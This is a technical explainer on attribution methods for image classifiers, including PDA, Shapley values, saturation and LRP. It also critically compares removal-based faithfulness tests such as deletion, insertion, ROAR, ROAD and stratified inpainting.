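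## Small functions on which the methods disagree

A function of two inputs is simple enough to calculate every method's scores exactly, so any disagreement must come from the methods' definitions rather than from noisy gradients, an imperfect sampler or too few samples. The three functions below represent situations that occur in photographs: two patches with nearly the same content, a patch that the classifier ignores but that resembles one it uses, and two patches that are each enough on their own for the prediction.

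### Two inputs that nearly repeat each other

Let $f = X_1 + X_2$. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for the brightness of two neighbouring patches of sky. We explain the case where both inputs equal 1, so the output is 2.

The gradient is 1 for each input. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, so its score is also 1. Marginal sampling replaces an input with draws that average 0, so it gives the same result.

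Conditional sampling gives a different score. If $X_2$ is 1, the expected value of $X_1$ is 0.9. As in the logistic regression earlier, an input's PDA score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its actual and expected values, which Blücher and colleagues show is exact for any linear function. Each input therefore scores 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, a tenth of what the other methods give.

The gap depends on the data, not the function. If the correlation were 0.99, the scores would fall to 0.01 with the same function and input values. At the original correlation, inputs of 1 and −1 would give PDA scores of 1.9 and −1.9, because each input would be far from its expected value given the other.

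The two scores of 0.1 also add up to much less than the inputs' joint effect. Removing both inputs at once lowers the output from 2 to an average of 0 with any of these fillers.

### Shapley values and an input that the function never uses

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

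$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what the input adds to a set. The weights make the sum equal to the input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could become known. With two inputs there are two orders, and PDA uses only the one in which the input comes last.

For $X_1 + X_2$ with conditional sampling, the expected output is 0 when neither input is known, 1.9 when one is known and 2 when both are. An input therefore adds 1.9 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1, whereas removing it alone gives it a credit of only 0.1.

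This is a drawback when the function uses only one of the inputs. Let $f = X_1$, with the same correlation and the same values. If $X_2$ is known first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.9, because $X_2$ predicts $X_1$ well. If it is known second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.45, even though $f$ does not use it, and $X_1$ gets (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

| Method | $X_1 + X_2$: scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ | $X_1$ alone: scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ |
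|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Removal by zero or marginal sampling | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Removal by conditional sampling (PDA) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0 |
| Shapley values, marginal sampling | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional sampling | 1, 1 | 0.55, 0.45 |

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call an input's contribution its pure effect when the input comes first and its full effect when it comes last. They fitted a model with four inputs, one of them irrelevant noise. With conditional sampling and a correlation of 0.9, the noise had as high a pure effect as the real inputs, while all the full effects were small. The table shows the same two errors, and Shapley values average over them.

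Blücher and colleagues point out that PDA gives a score of exactly zero to any input that a function does not use, because replacing that input cannot change the output. In an image, this guarantee applies to whole windows. Because the windows overlap, an unused pixel next to an important one can still get a high score.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether 0.45 is a mistake. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same function with two binary inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values assign 0.25 to the unused input. Janzing et al. conclude that marginal sampling is correct in principle, not just an approximation to conditional sampling that takes less computation.

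Their argument is causal. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, however things in the world are related. Setting one input by hand does not alter the others, so the others should keep their ordinary distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten measurements, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. The paper warns that in a fairness audit, such a score could make a model appear to use a feature it never receives.

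Shapley's axioms do not settle the disagreement because they are conditions on $v$, which depends on the sampler as well as on the function. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, a player who never adds anything gets zero, interchangeable players get equal scores, and the scores for a sum of games are the sums of the scores. With conditional sampling, $X_2$ adds something to $v$, so it can get a nonzero score without violating these conditions, even though $f$ never uses it.

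The case for marginal sampling assumes that an unused input should score zero. That is right if the scores are meant to show what the function computes, but not obviously right if they are meant to show what the inputs reveal about the output. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, explain that the conditional expectation predicts the model's output from partial information with the smallest mean squared error. By that measure, someone who knew only $X_2$ should guess 0.9.

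Conditional sampling gives $X_2$ unwanted credit only when the method also measures what $X_2$ adds while $X_1$ is unknown. PDA samples conditionally too, but the table shows that it gives $X_2$ zero, so the second premise, that conditional sampling causes the credit, is only partly true.

Marginal sampling also assumes that the function's outputs are meaningful for the input combinations it creates. This holds for $f = X_1$. But when $X_1$ is fixed at 1, about 55% of marginal draws for $X_2$ fall outside the range that contains 95% of the values $X_2$ actually takes in that case, and a neural network's output there could be anything. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as the clearest reason to avoid marginal sampling.

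They tested for the danger with an outlier detector and artificial data. In a normal example, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five read the opposite value. The detector was always right, but marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five inputs highest in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two thirds with the most. Conditional values failed far less often. The test somewhat favours conditional sampling, because the expected answer describes why the example is unusual, which is a fact about the data. Their other finding, that marginal sampling combined ordinary values into mixtures the detector often classified as outliers, is harder to dismiss.

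Frye and colleagues also assume that two models with the same outputs on all realistic data should get the same explanation. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. The marginal result would mislead someone investigating discrimination, because the adjusted network can reach the same decisions through features related to sex.

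The same premise can hide an important difference between image classifiers. If every waterbird in the data appears over water, a network that recognises birds and a network that recognises water give the same outputs, so their conditional Shapley values would be identical. The two networks would give different outputs for a photograph of a duck in a forest, and the accuracy of the waterbird classifier described earlier did fall sharply when the backgrounds changed.

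In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application, and they test two cases. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist wants to know about genes.

For the loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and set each applicant's features to their averages, in the order each explanation ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the algebra, since in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Janzing and colleagues' own experiments, which measure error against the formula for the marginal score, have a similar weakness.

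Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. Chen and colleagues then used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and credit in the marginal values was also spread across those genes. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

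*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, setting inputs by hand, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but also counting indirect effects. In the example, $X_2$ would get credit if it caused $X_1$, but not if the two merely shared a cause. Neighbouring pixels mostly share causes in the scene, such as an object or a light source, so for photographs this approach would usually agree with marginal sampling. There is still no single standard, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes and compares both variants.

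Blücher and colleagues describe PDA as true to both the model and the data. The claim that it is true to the model holds for high scores, because a region that the classifier ignores cannot receive one. The claim is weaker for low scores, which are ambiguous for the reason given earlier. In the table, for example, $X_1$ completely determines the output but scores only 0.1.

### Two inputs that each suffice

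Like correlation, saturation can make inputs redundant, but it comes from the function and can occur even if the inputs are independent. The function $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ rises with the sum of its inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1.

The gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs, and so is gradient times input. Setting either input alone to zero leaves the output at 1, so both removal scores are zero too. PDA gives the same result if the replacements are never negative, however the analyst samples them. Yet setting both inputs to zero would reduce the output to 0, so the inputs should get some credit.

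Integrated gradients starts at (0, 0) and raises both inputs together. The output rises for the first half of the path and then stays flat, which gives each input 0.5. Shapley values with zero as the filler also give each input 0.5, since whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

The two methods agree here because the inputs are interchangeable. They disagree on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5, 1), where integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_2$, while Shapley values give 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for the Shapley values in this example, but this is an error. By their own definition, either input alone leaves the minimum at 0, and adding the other raises it to 1.

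With LRP, the answer can depend on how a network computes the function. Two ReLU networks produce $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ for all non-negative inputs:

$$\text{A: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad\quad \text{B: } 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At (1, 1), the first neuron of network A contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes −1. The positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to the first neuron, which divides it equally between the inputs, so each scores 0.5. In network B, the only neuron is inactive and the whole output comes from the constant 1, which receives all the relevance, so both inputs score zero. Basic LRP gives zero in both networks because it equals gradient times input.

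Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection to a method that applies Shapley values layer by layer. For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, the method gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. Shapley values applied to the whole function at once give 1/3 each. Scores that depend on how the network is built cannot describe the function, because A and B are the same function over this range, but an analyst who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output might accept them.

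### A zebra without its head

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, argue that saturation makes PDA fail on real classifiers. They took a photograph of two zebras and removed a head from one copy and parts of a body from two others. Five networks classified all the versions with high confidence. AlexNet's probability for "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 throughout. The largest drop was DenseNet's, from 0.9805 to 0.9711, when the head was missing. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion.

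The experiment shows convincingly that saturation can happen, but one photograph cannot show how common it is. Gu and Tresp also measured plain differences in probability, which are much less sensitive near 1 than Zintgraf and colleagues' weight of evidence. When the head was removed from the image, VGG-16's probability fell by 0.0004, from 0.9999 to 0.9995, but the odds fell by a factor of five, or 2.3 bits. The Laplace correction would reduce this to about 0.5 bits, and both bit values are rough because the probabilities were rounded to four decimals. The head would still have appeared on a VGG-16 map. For AlexNet, the published figures show no change on any scale.

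Their remedy, contextual PDA, removes everything except one region. Write $f(x_j)$ for the prediction when only region $j$ is known. The shortfall $f(x) - f(x_j)$ belongs to all the other regions, and the method divides it equally among them:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_j)\bigr]$$

Gu and Tresp use $\max(1, 1, 0)$ to show how ordinary PDA differs from their contextual version. Ordinary PDA gives all three inputs a score of zero, because removing any one of them leaves the output at 1. Contextual PDA keeps one input at a time and attributes any drop in the output to the inputs it removed. Keeping only the first or second input leaves the output at 1, but keeping only the third lowers it to 0. The first two inputs share that drop equally and score 0.5 each, while the third scores zero.

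The example works because it contains an irrelevant input. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), each input alone produces the full output, so there is no shortfall to divide and contextual PDA gives both inputs zero, as does the method it replaces. The formula ranks regions by the output each produces alone, but the size of a score depends on what else is in the image. Gu and Tresp mention using $f(x_i)$ itself as an alternative, which would give each input 1 here, but they reject it because it can never be negative.

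On photographs, Gu and Tresp cut out a patch, usually 20 by 20 pixels, enlarge it to the size of a full image and classify it, instead of sampling the rest of the image. A map for VGG-16 took 43 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for PDA. But a patch covering 0.8% of a photograph, magnified elevenfold, is a strange input for a network trained on whole scenes. Gu and Tresp accept that the method needs classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and position, and say that it does not suit networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

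The evaluation covered each map's highest-scoring point with a 9-by-9 patch of average colour and measured the fall in log-odds, averaged over 1,000 images. Contextual PDA did better than PDA and LIME. This is some evidence that its peaks lie on useful pixels, but little evidence about the rest of the map. It is also an odd test for a method meant to correct for saturation, because removing one small region barely changes a saturated classifier's output.

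### Interactions, calibration and logarithms

Blücher and colleagues reply that PDA needs no such change, because an analyst can remove two regions together. The interaction of two regions is the drop when both are missing, minus the drops when each is missing alone. All three measurements use replacements drawn without using the contents of either region.

Suppose the inputs of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 3/4. At (1, 1), removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 3/4. Each input therefore scores 0 on its own, and the interaction between them accounts for the whole drop of 1/4.

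The pairwise calculation also helps, in a different way, with the correlated sum $X_1 + X_2$. The sampler no longer conditions on the other input, so each input has an effect of 1 instead of 0.1, and the interaction is zero. An analyst can therefore tell redundancy in the data from redundancy in the function, which isn't possible with single scores.

Measuring pairs of inputs is not always enough. If any one of three inputs suffices, removing two of them changes nothing, and the effect appears only when all three are missing. The stripes of a zebra may be redundant in this way. Covering every combination of $N$ regions takes $2^N$ terms, as Blücher and colleagues acknowledge, and even 50 superpixels form 1,225 pairs. They suggest measuring interactions only for the regions with the highest individual scores, as they did for digits and birds. Under complete saturation, however, each region's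 individual score is zero, so the scores cannot show which regions to select.

Calibration is their specific answer to Gu and Tresp. It helps when a removal changes the logits but the probability is too close to 1 to show it. In a two-class network, for example, if the gap between the logits falls from 9 to 7, the probability falls by only 0.0008. If calibration divides the logits by 3, the probability falls by 0.041, about fifty times as much. Calibration cannot help when the removal does not change the logits. Gu and Tresp repeated their zebra test on the logits and found that saturation persisted in some networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet, so calibration alone would not have been enough for those networks.

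Blücher and colleagues also extend their case for log ratios, described earlier, to Shapley values. Logarithms help keep the scores of independent regions separate, but they don't correct for saturation. For example, removing the zebra's head has a log-ratio score of only 0.0006 bits for VGG-16.

Finally, they compared PDA with Shapley values on a known function. It had 25 inputs with a correlation of 0.3. Ten of these mattered, through their squares and 20 products of pairs, and the other pairs added a little noise. The table shows how well each method separated the relevant inputs and pairs from the rest over 200 samples. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

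| | PDA, 10 runs | Shapley, 10 runs | PDA, 600 runs | Shapley, 600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant inputs | 0.915 | 0.567 | 0.925 | 0.801 |
| Relevant pairs | 0.726 | 0.496 | 0.717 | 0.564 |

PDA was clearly better on a small computational budget. Part of its lead comes from sampling error in the Shapley values, which are defined over more than 33 million sets of inputs and were still improving at 600 runs. The function also suits PDA, because squares and products never saturate and a correlation of 0.3 leaves each input mostly unpredictable from the others. A function in which any one of several inputs is sufficient, like the stripes of a zebra, would have been a harder test of the reply to Gu and Tresp.

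## How removal tests measure faithfulness and where they fail

A removal test checks a relevance map by replacing regions of the image in the order the map ranks them and recording how the classifier's output changes. If the map is faithful, replacing the top-ranked regions should lower the output quickly. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) traces the idea to pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues applied to handwritten digits in the paper that introduced LRP. Later versions, called deletion and insertion, often work with patches instead of single pixels. Both are still common. *Less is More* (2025), for example, uses them to evaluate maps for CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

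### Deletion and insertion

Let $f$ be the classifier's output for the class, and let $x^{\text{top}}_{k}$ be the image after a filler has replaced its $k$ highest-ranked regions. Plotting $f$ against $k$ gives a curve, and the deletion score is the area under it. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, compute the area as an average over $L$ steps:

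$$\mathrm{Del}_{\text{most first}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{\text{top}}_{k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Del}_{\text{least first}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{\text{bottom}}_{k}\big)$$

If the analyst removes the most relevant regions first, a low score is good. In the second formula, the analyst removes the lowest-ranked regions first, so the output should stay high and a high score is good.

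Insertion starts from an image of pure filler and restores regions from the top of the ranking, so a larger area under the curve is better. Restoring the top regions gives the same image as removing all the others, so if both tests use the same filler and cover the whole image, insertion produces the same images as least-relevant-first deletion, in reverse order. Agreement between those two tests is therefore not independent confirmation. Gevaert and colleagues stop deleting after 15% of the pixels because the image looks less and less like a photograph beyond that point.

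The order of removal can determine which map scores better. A hypothetical photograph of two geese is divided into four regions: left head, left body, right head and right body. The classifier gives "goose" a probability of 0.9 if at least one goose is complete and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks the regions, from most to least relevant, as left head, right head, left body, right body. Another ranks them as left head, left body, right head, right body.

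| Regions removed | Heads-first map, most relevant first | Left-goose map, most relevant first | Heads-first map, least relevant first | Left-goose map, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Removing the most relevant regions first favours the heads-first map, 0.3 to 0.5, because losing both heads makes both geese harder to recognise. Removing the least relevant regions first favours the left-goose map, 0.5 to 0.3, because one complete goose survives for longer. Neither map is mistaken, since removing the heads is the quickest way to destroy the prediction and the left goose is enough to sustain it. The symmetric relevance gain, a later score that subtracts the most-first area from the least-first area, would rate the two maps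 equal.

### Images unlike the training data

A photograph full of grey pixels is an out-of-distribution input, so the output may fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence was removed. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran VGG-16 on the results. At first, the output fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they followed Grad-CAM's ranking, which, taken at face value, would mean that a random map was more faithful than Grad-CAM.

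Scattered pixels seem to be part of the explanation. The three methods that did best in Wang and Wang's comparison, including plain gradients, all mark isolated pixels, while Grad-CAM marks connected areas. To separate the effect of scatter from that of content, they used Grad-CAM to select between 15,000 and 30,000 pixels and then masked pixels at random within that set. The output fell faster than when they masked pixels in Grad-CAM's own order or at random across the whole image. Scatter and content both lower the output, and a deletion curve does not show how much each contributes.

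In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time. The new networks have seen the replaced pixels in training, and if the map is good, removing its top-ranked pixels makes their accuracy fall sharply.

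A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Randomly removing 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the class, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on.

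Hooker and colleagues also tested removal on a dataset where they knew that only four of the 16 features were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, removing the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell early when they didn't retrain the model, which would wrongly suggest that the ranking was good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features, after 75% of the features were gone.

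On three datasets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

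But ROAR tests a retrained network, which differs from the original. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that it measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which pixels the original model uses. Suppose a classifier recognises balloons only by the sky around them, so a faithful map marks the sky. Once ROAR has removed the sky from every picture, the new network can learn to recognise the balloons themselves. Its accuracy then stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor score.

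Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That inference seems too strong, because a map that simply marked the main object in each photograph could lower the accuracy of any new network, whatever the original one relied on. Their two most successful variants did appear to remove whole objects. They also point out that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant evidence is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

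A map's smoothness also affects its ROAR score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10. The detailed maps from its own method scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, but did about as well after they were smoothed.

### Training with one missing patch

Hesse and colleagues adapt the network to missing patches once, before testing any maps, so they don't have to train a new network for every method. To compute their in-domain single deletion score, they remove one patch at a time.

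One removal test divides each image into 16 patches. An existing network is first trained for 30 more rounds, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the images. The test then blanks out each patch of a test image in turn and records how far the class's logit falls. For each map, it sums the scores inside each patch and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the 16 falls. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The final score is the average over the whole ImageNet evaluation set.

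The extra training changed the network only a little. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images went from 76.12% to 76.92%. With the patch whose removal did the most harm taken out, the training raised accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97%. The probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and adapted networks, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Even this small adaptation changed which method scored highest. With the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and a version of integrated gradients that starts from random colours scored 0.261. With the adapted network, integrated gradients scored 0.255 and Grad-CAM scored 0.236. Those were the best scores of any method that works on standard networks, so even the leading maps predicted the effects of removing a patch rather poorly. Replacing the blank patches with random colours or a blur, in both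 training and testing, barely changed the ranking of methods, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96.

BagNet, a network designed to combine evidence from many small patches, scored 0.797 with its own built-in maps. Hesse and colleagues note that single-deletion tests treat a model as if it processed each feature independently. BagNet comes close to doing so, so its high score makes sense. In an ordinary network, regions interact. For the two geese, removing any one region leaves the probability at 0.9, so the test would have no differences to rank. The test also doesn't measure detail within a patch, and most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 when Hesse and colleagues tried 64 smaller patches.

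Whether a test removes one patch or many also affects how useful the signs of attribution scores are. In ordinary deletion, which removes patches cumulatively, integrated gradients improved from 0.162 to 0.264 when Hesse and colleagues discarded the signs. In the single-patch test, the same change lowered its result from 0.196 to 0.111. They suggest that the sign matters more when the altered image is close to the original. When they recomputed the map after every step of ordinary deletion, keeping the signs worked better there too.

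### Masks that give away the class

The blank patches in that test are placed at random, so their positions contain no information about the class. ROAR derives its masks from the maps, so the positions of its masks do contain such information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers that area. A retrained network can then classify the image from the position of the covered area alone.

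They describe the effect using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask showing which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If the filler is easy to recognise, the mask can be inferred from the image, so the last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

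The masks can leak a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white masks with no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network given the complete photographs. Another small network could identify, almost without error, which pixels had been filled with the average colour.

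This leakage undermines ROAR's comparison with random rankings, because a random mask contains no information about the class. A map that locates the object may keep the retrained network's accuracy high because its masks outline the object. Some of the "worse than random" results may therefore be due to leakage, although Rong and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, not on Hooker and colleagues' datasets.

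The ROAD ("remove and debias") test makes the filled pixels harder to spot. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four that share a side and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regular pattern.

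Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. With the average colour as filler, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without it. With the new filler, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the new filler moved integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, whose masks had leaked heavily, from worst to best of the four integrated-gradients methods. It was already the best of them when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

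The new filler also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Skipping retraining reduced the time to test one method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement between the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, and the geese example shows that two reasonable maps can swap ranks without any leak. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the same bias could affect both orders. When ROAD fills a large connected area, its weighted averages can produce only a smooth smear with added noise, which photographs don't normally contain.

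### Inpainting towards the runner-up class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* fills the removed pixels with generated content instead of a smear. Its test, stratified inpainting, counts a changed prediction as a success for the map only if the new class was originally ranked second. Ordinary deletion also counts changes such as a dog image being reclassified as "jigsaw puzzle".

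The procedure averages the map over 16-by-16 patches and selects the top 10%. Stable Diffusion repaints those patches, with the name of the classifier's runner-up class as the prompt. If the classifier then ranks that class first, the map's score is between 0 and 1; otherwise it is 0. The procedure continues in steps up to 50% of the patches.

The analyst makes a new map of the repainted image for the runner-up class. The number of points depends on the share of this map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted area or where the original map already showed evidence for that class. This check is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change.

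As evidence for the test, the researchers measured how far it separated real methods from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

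Inpainting separated them best on the three convolutional networks, though it was only modestly better than blurring on ResNet-50, and blurring was slightly better on the transformer. A wide separation is useful but does not show that the test ranks the real methods correctly. Because the maps are averaged over patches, the test also evaluates only a coarse version of a finely detailed map.

The points are a more serious weakness because they depend on the method under test. A method that marks the same area whatever the class or repainting would receive full points every time the prediction changed, because the top pixels of its new map would all lie in the repainted area. The methods described earlier, whose maps barely depend on the class, come close to doing this. A change of prediction is also ambiguous, since a generator that paints a convincing wolf over some grass may change "husky"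 to "wolf" even if the classifier had ignored the grass.

In a user study, 22 people gave 656 answers comparing the map that scored best under stratified inpainting with the one that scored best under an older test. They overwhelmingly preferred the inpainting test's top map, which the paper presents as a sign of both faithfulness and plausibility. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this preference is evidence only of plausibility. The test also works only for classes that the generator can draw, which for ResNet-50 and VGG were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

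### Removal methods under removal tests

Removal tests cannot be neutral between methods, because occlusion and PDA define relevance as the effect of removal. Suppose an analyst makes an occlusion map with grey squares and then runs a deletion test with the same squares and the same grey. The top-ranked square is the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other map can do better at the first step. If the squares' effects are additive, no other map can do better at any later step either.

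The in-domain single deletion score is the clearest case of this circularity because its 16 measured falls are themselves an occlusion map. An occlusion map of the adapted network with the same patches and filler would score a perfect 1 wherever the falls differ, so the score could not be used to judge the method. For the 23 methods that Hesse and colleagues tested, which did not include occlusion, the score measures how well a map predicts the effect of blanking out one patch.

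PDA has the same advantage when the test uses PDA's own sampler. If a PDA map gives the sky a high score because the sampler produces false texture there, a deletion test with that sampler will produce the same texture, and the resulting fall in the classifier's output will appear to confirm the map. Using a different filler in the test prevents this error from counting in the map's favour, but it does not make the test neutral because, as Wang and Wang note, nobody has justified any filler as truly uninformative.

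Removal methods lose some of this advantage when regions interact. In the example of the two geese, occlusion gives all four regions a score of zero, so how well it does in a deletion test depends on how the software breaks ties, and a method that accounts for combinations of regions could beat it. Circularity therefore favours removal methods most when the test removes only a few regions and the classifier is not saturated.

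Removal tests put gradient saliency at a disadvantage because it does not measure contributions. In the investment example from Ancona and colleagues, the investment with the larger derivative contributed less to the capital. A deletion test that sets each investment to zero would therefore score the ranking by derivative as worse than the ranking by contribution. Wang and Wang make the same point about linear classifiers and conclude that a test can fairly evaluate a method only if the two are designed for compatible purposes. These tests cannot show whether removal is the right thing to measure, but an analyst who wants to know the effects of removal can still use them to check whether LRP, which is much faster, predicts those effects well enough.

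### The right output by another route

A map can also do well in a removal test because the altered images activate different parts of the network. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. They demonstrated it with maps built only to get high insertion scores. Their optimiser adjusts a nested series of masks, which replace from 10% to 90% of the image, to maximise the class score from the visible pixels. The map is the average of these masks.

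On ImageNet with ResNet-50, these maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, even though they looked like fragmented noise. Their deletion score of 0.207 was worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139, so reporting both scores would have given some warning.

Zhang and McMillan tested whether the network was still using the same features by switching off feature channels in its last block. For each original photograph, they switched off the channel that contributed most to the prediction, then the next, and so on until the probability fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with all these channels off. If a map depends on the features behind the original prediction, its insertion score should drop considerably.

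| Map | Share of insertion score left, VGG-16 | Share of insertion score left, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 39% | 43% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 37% | 41% |
| Optimised for insertion | 79% | 82% |

Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, so the choice of channels mattered. Optimising the maps had produced pixel patterns that led to the same class mostly through other channels. Extremal Perturbation also searches for a mask but restricts it to smooth shapes. Its maps behaved normally, which suggests that searching is harmful mainly when the patterns are unrestricted.

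In another test, the optimiser started from a black image. It still obtained the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of attempts on convolutional networks and 99.5% on a vision transformer. The image contained no object, so the evidence for the class must have come from the masking itself.

Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. With the strictest version, the ResNet-50 maps had an insertion score of 0.590, still slightly above Grad-CAM's, and kept 42% of it when the channels were off, in line with ordinary methods. The success rate with black images fell to 0.1%.

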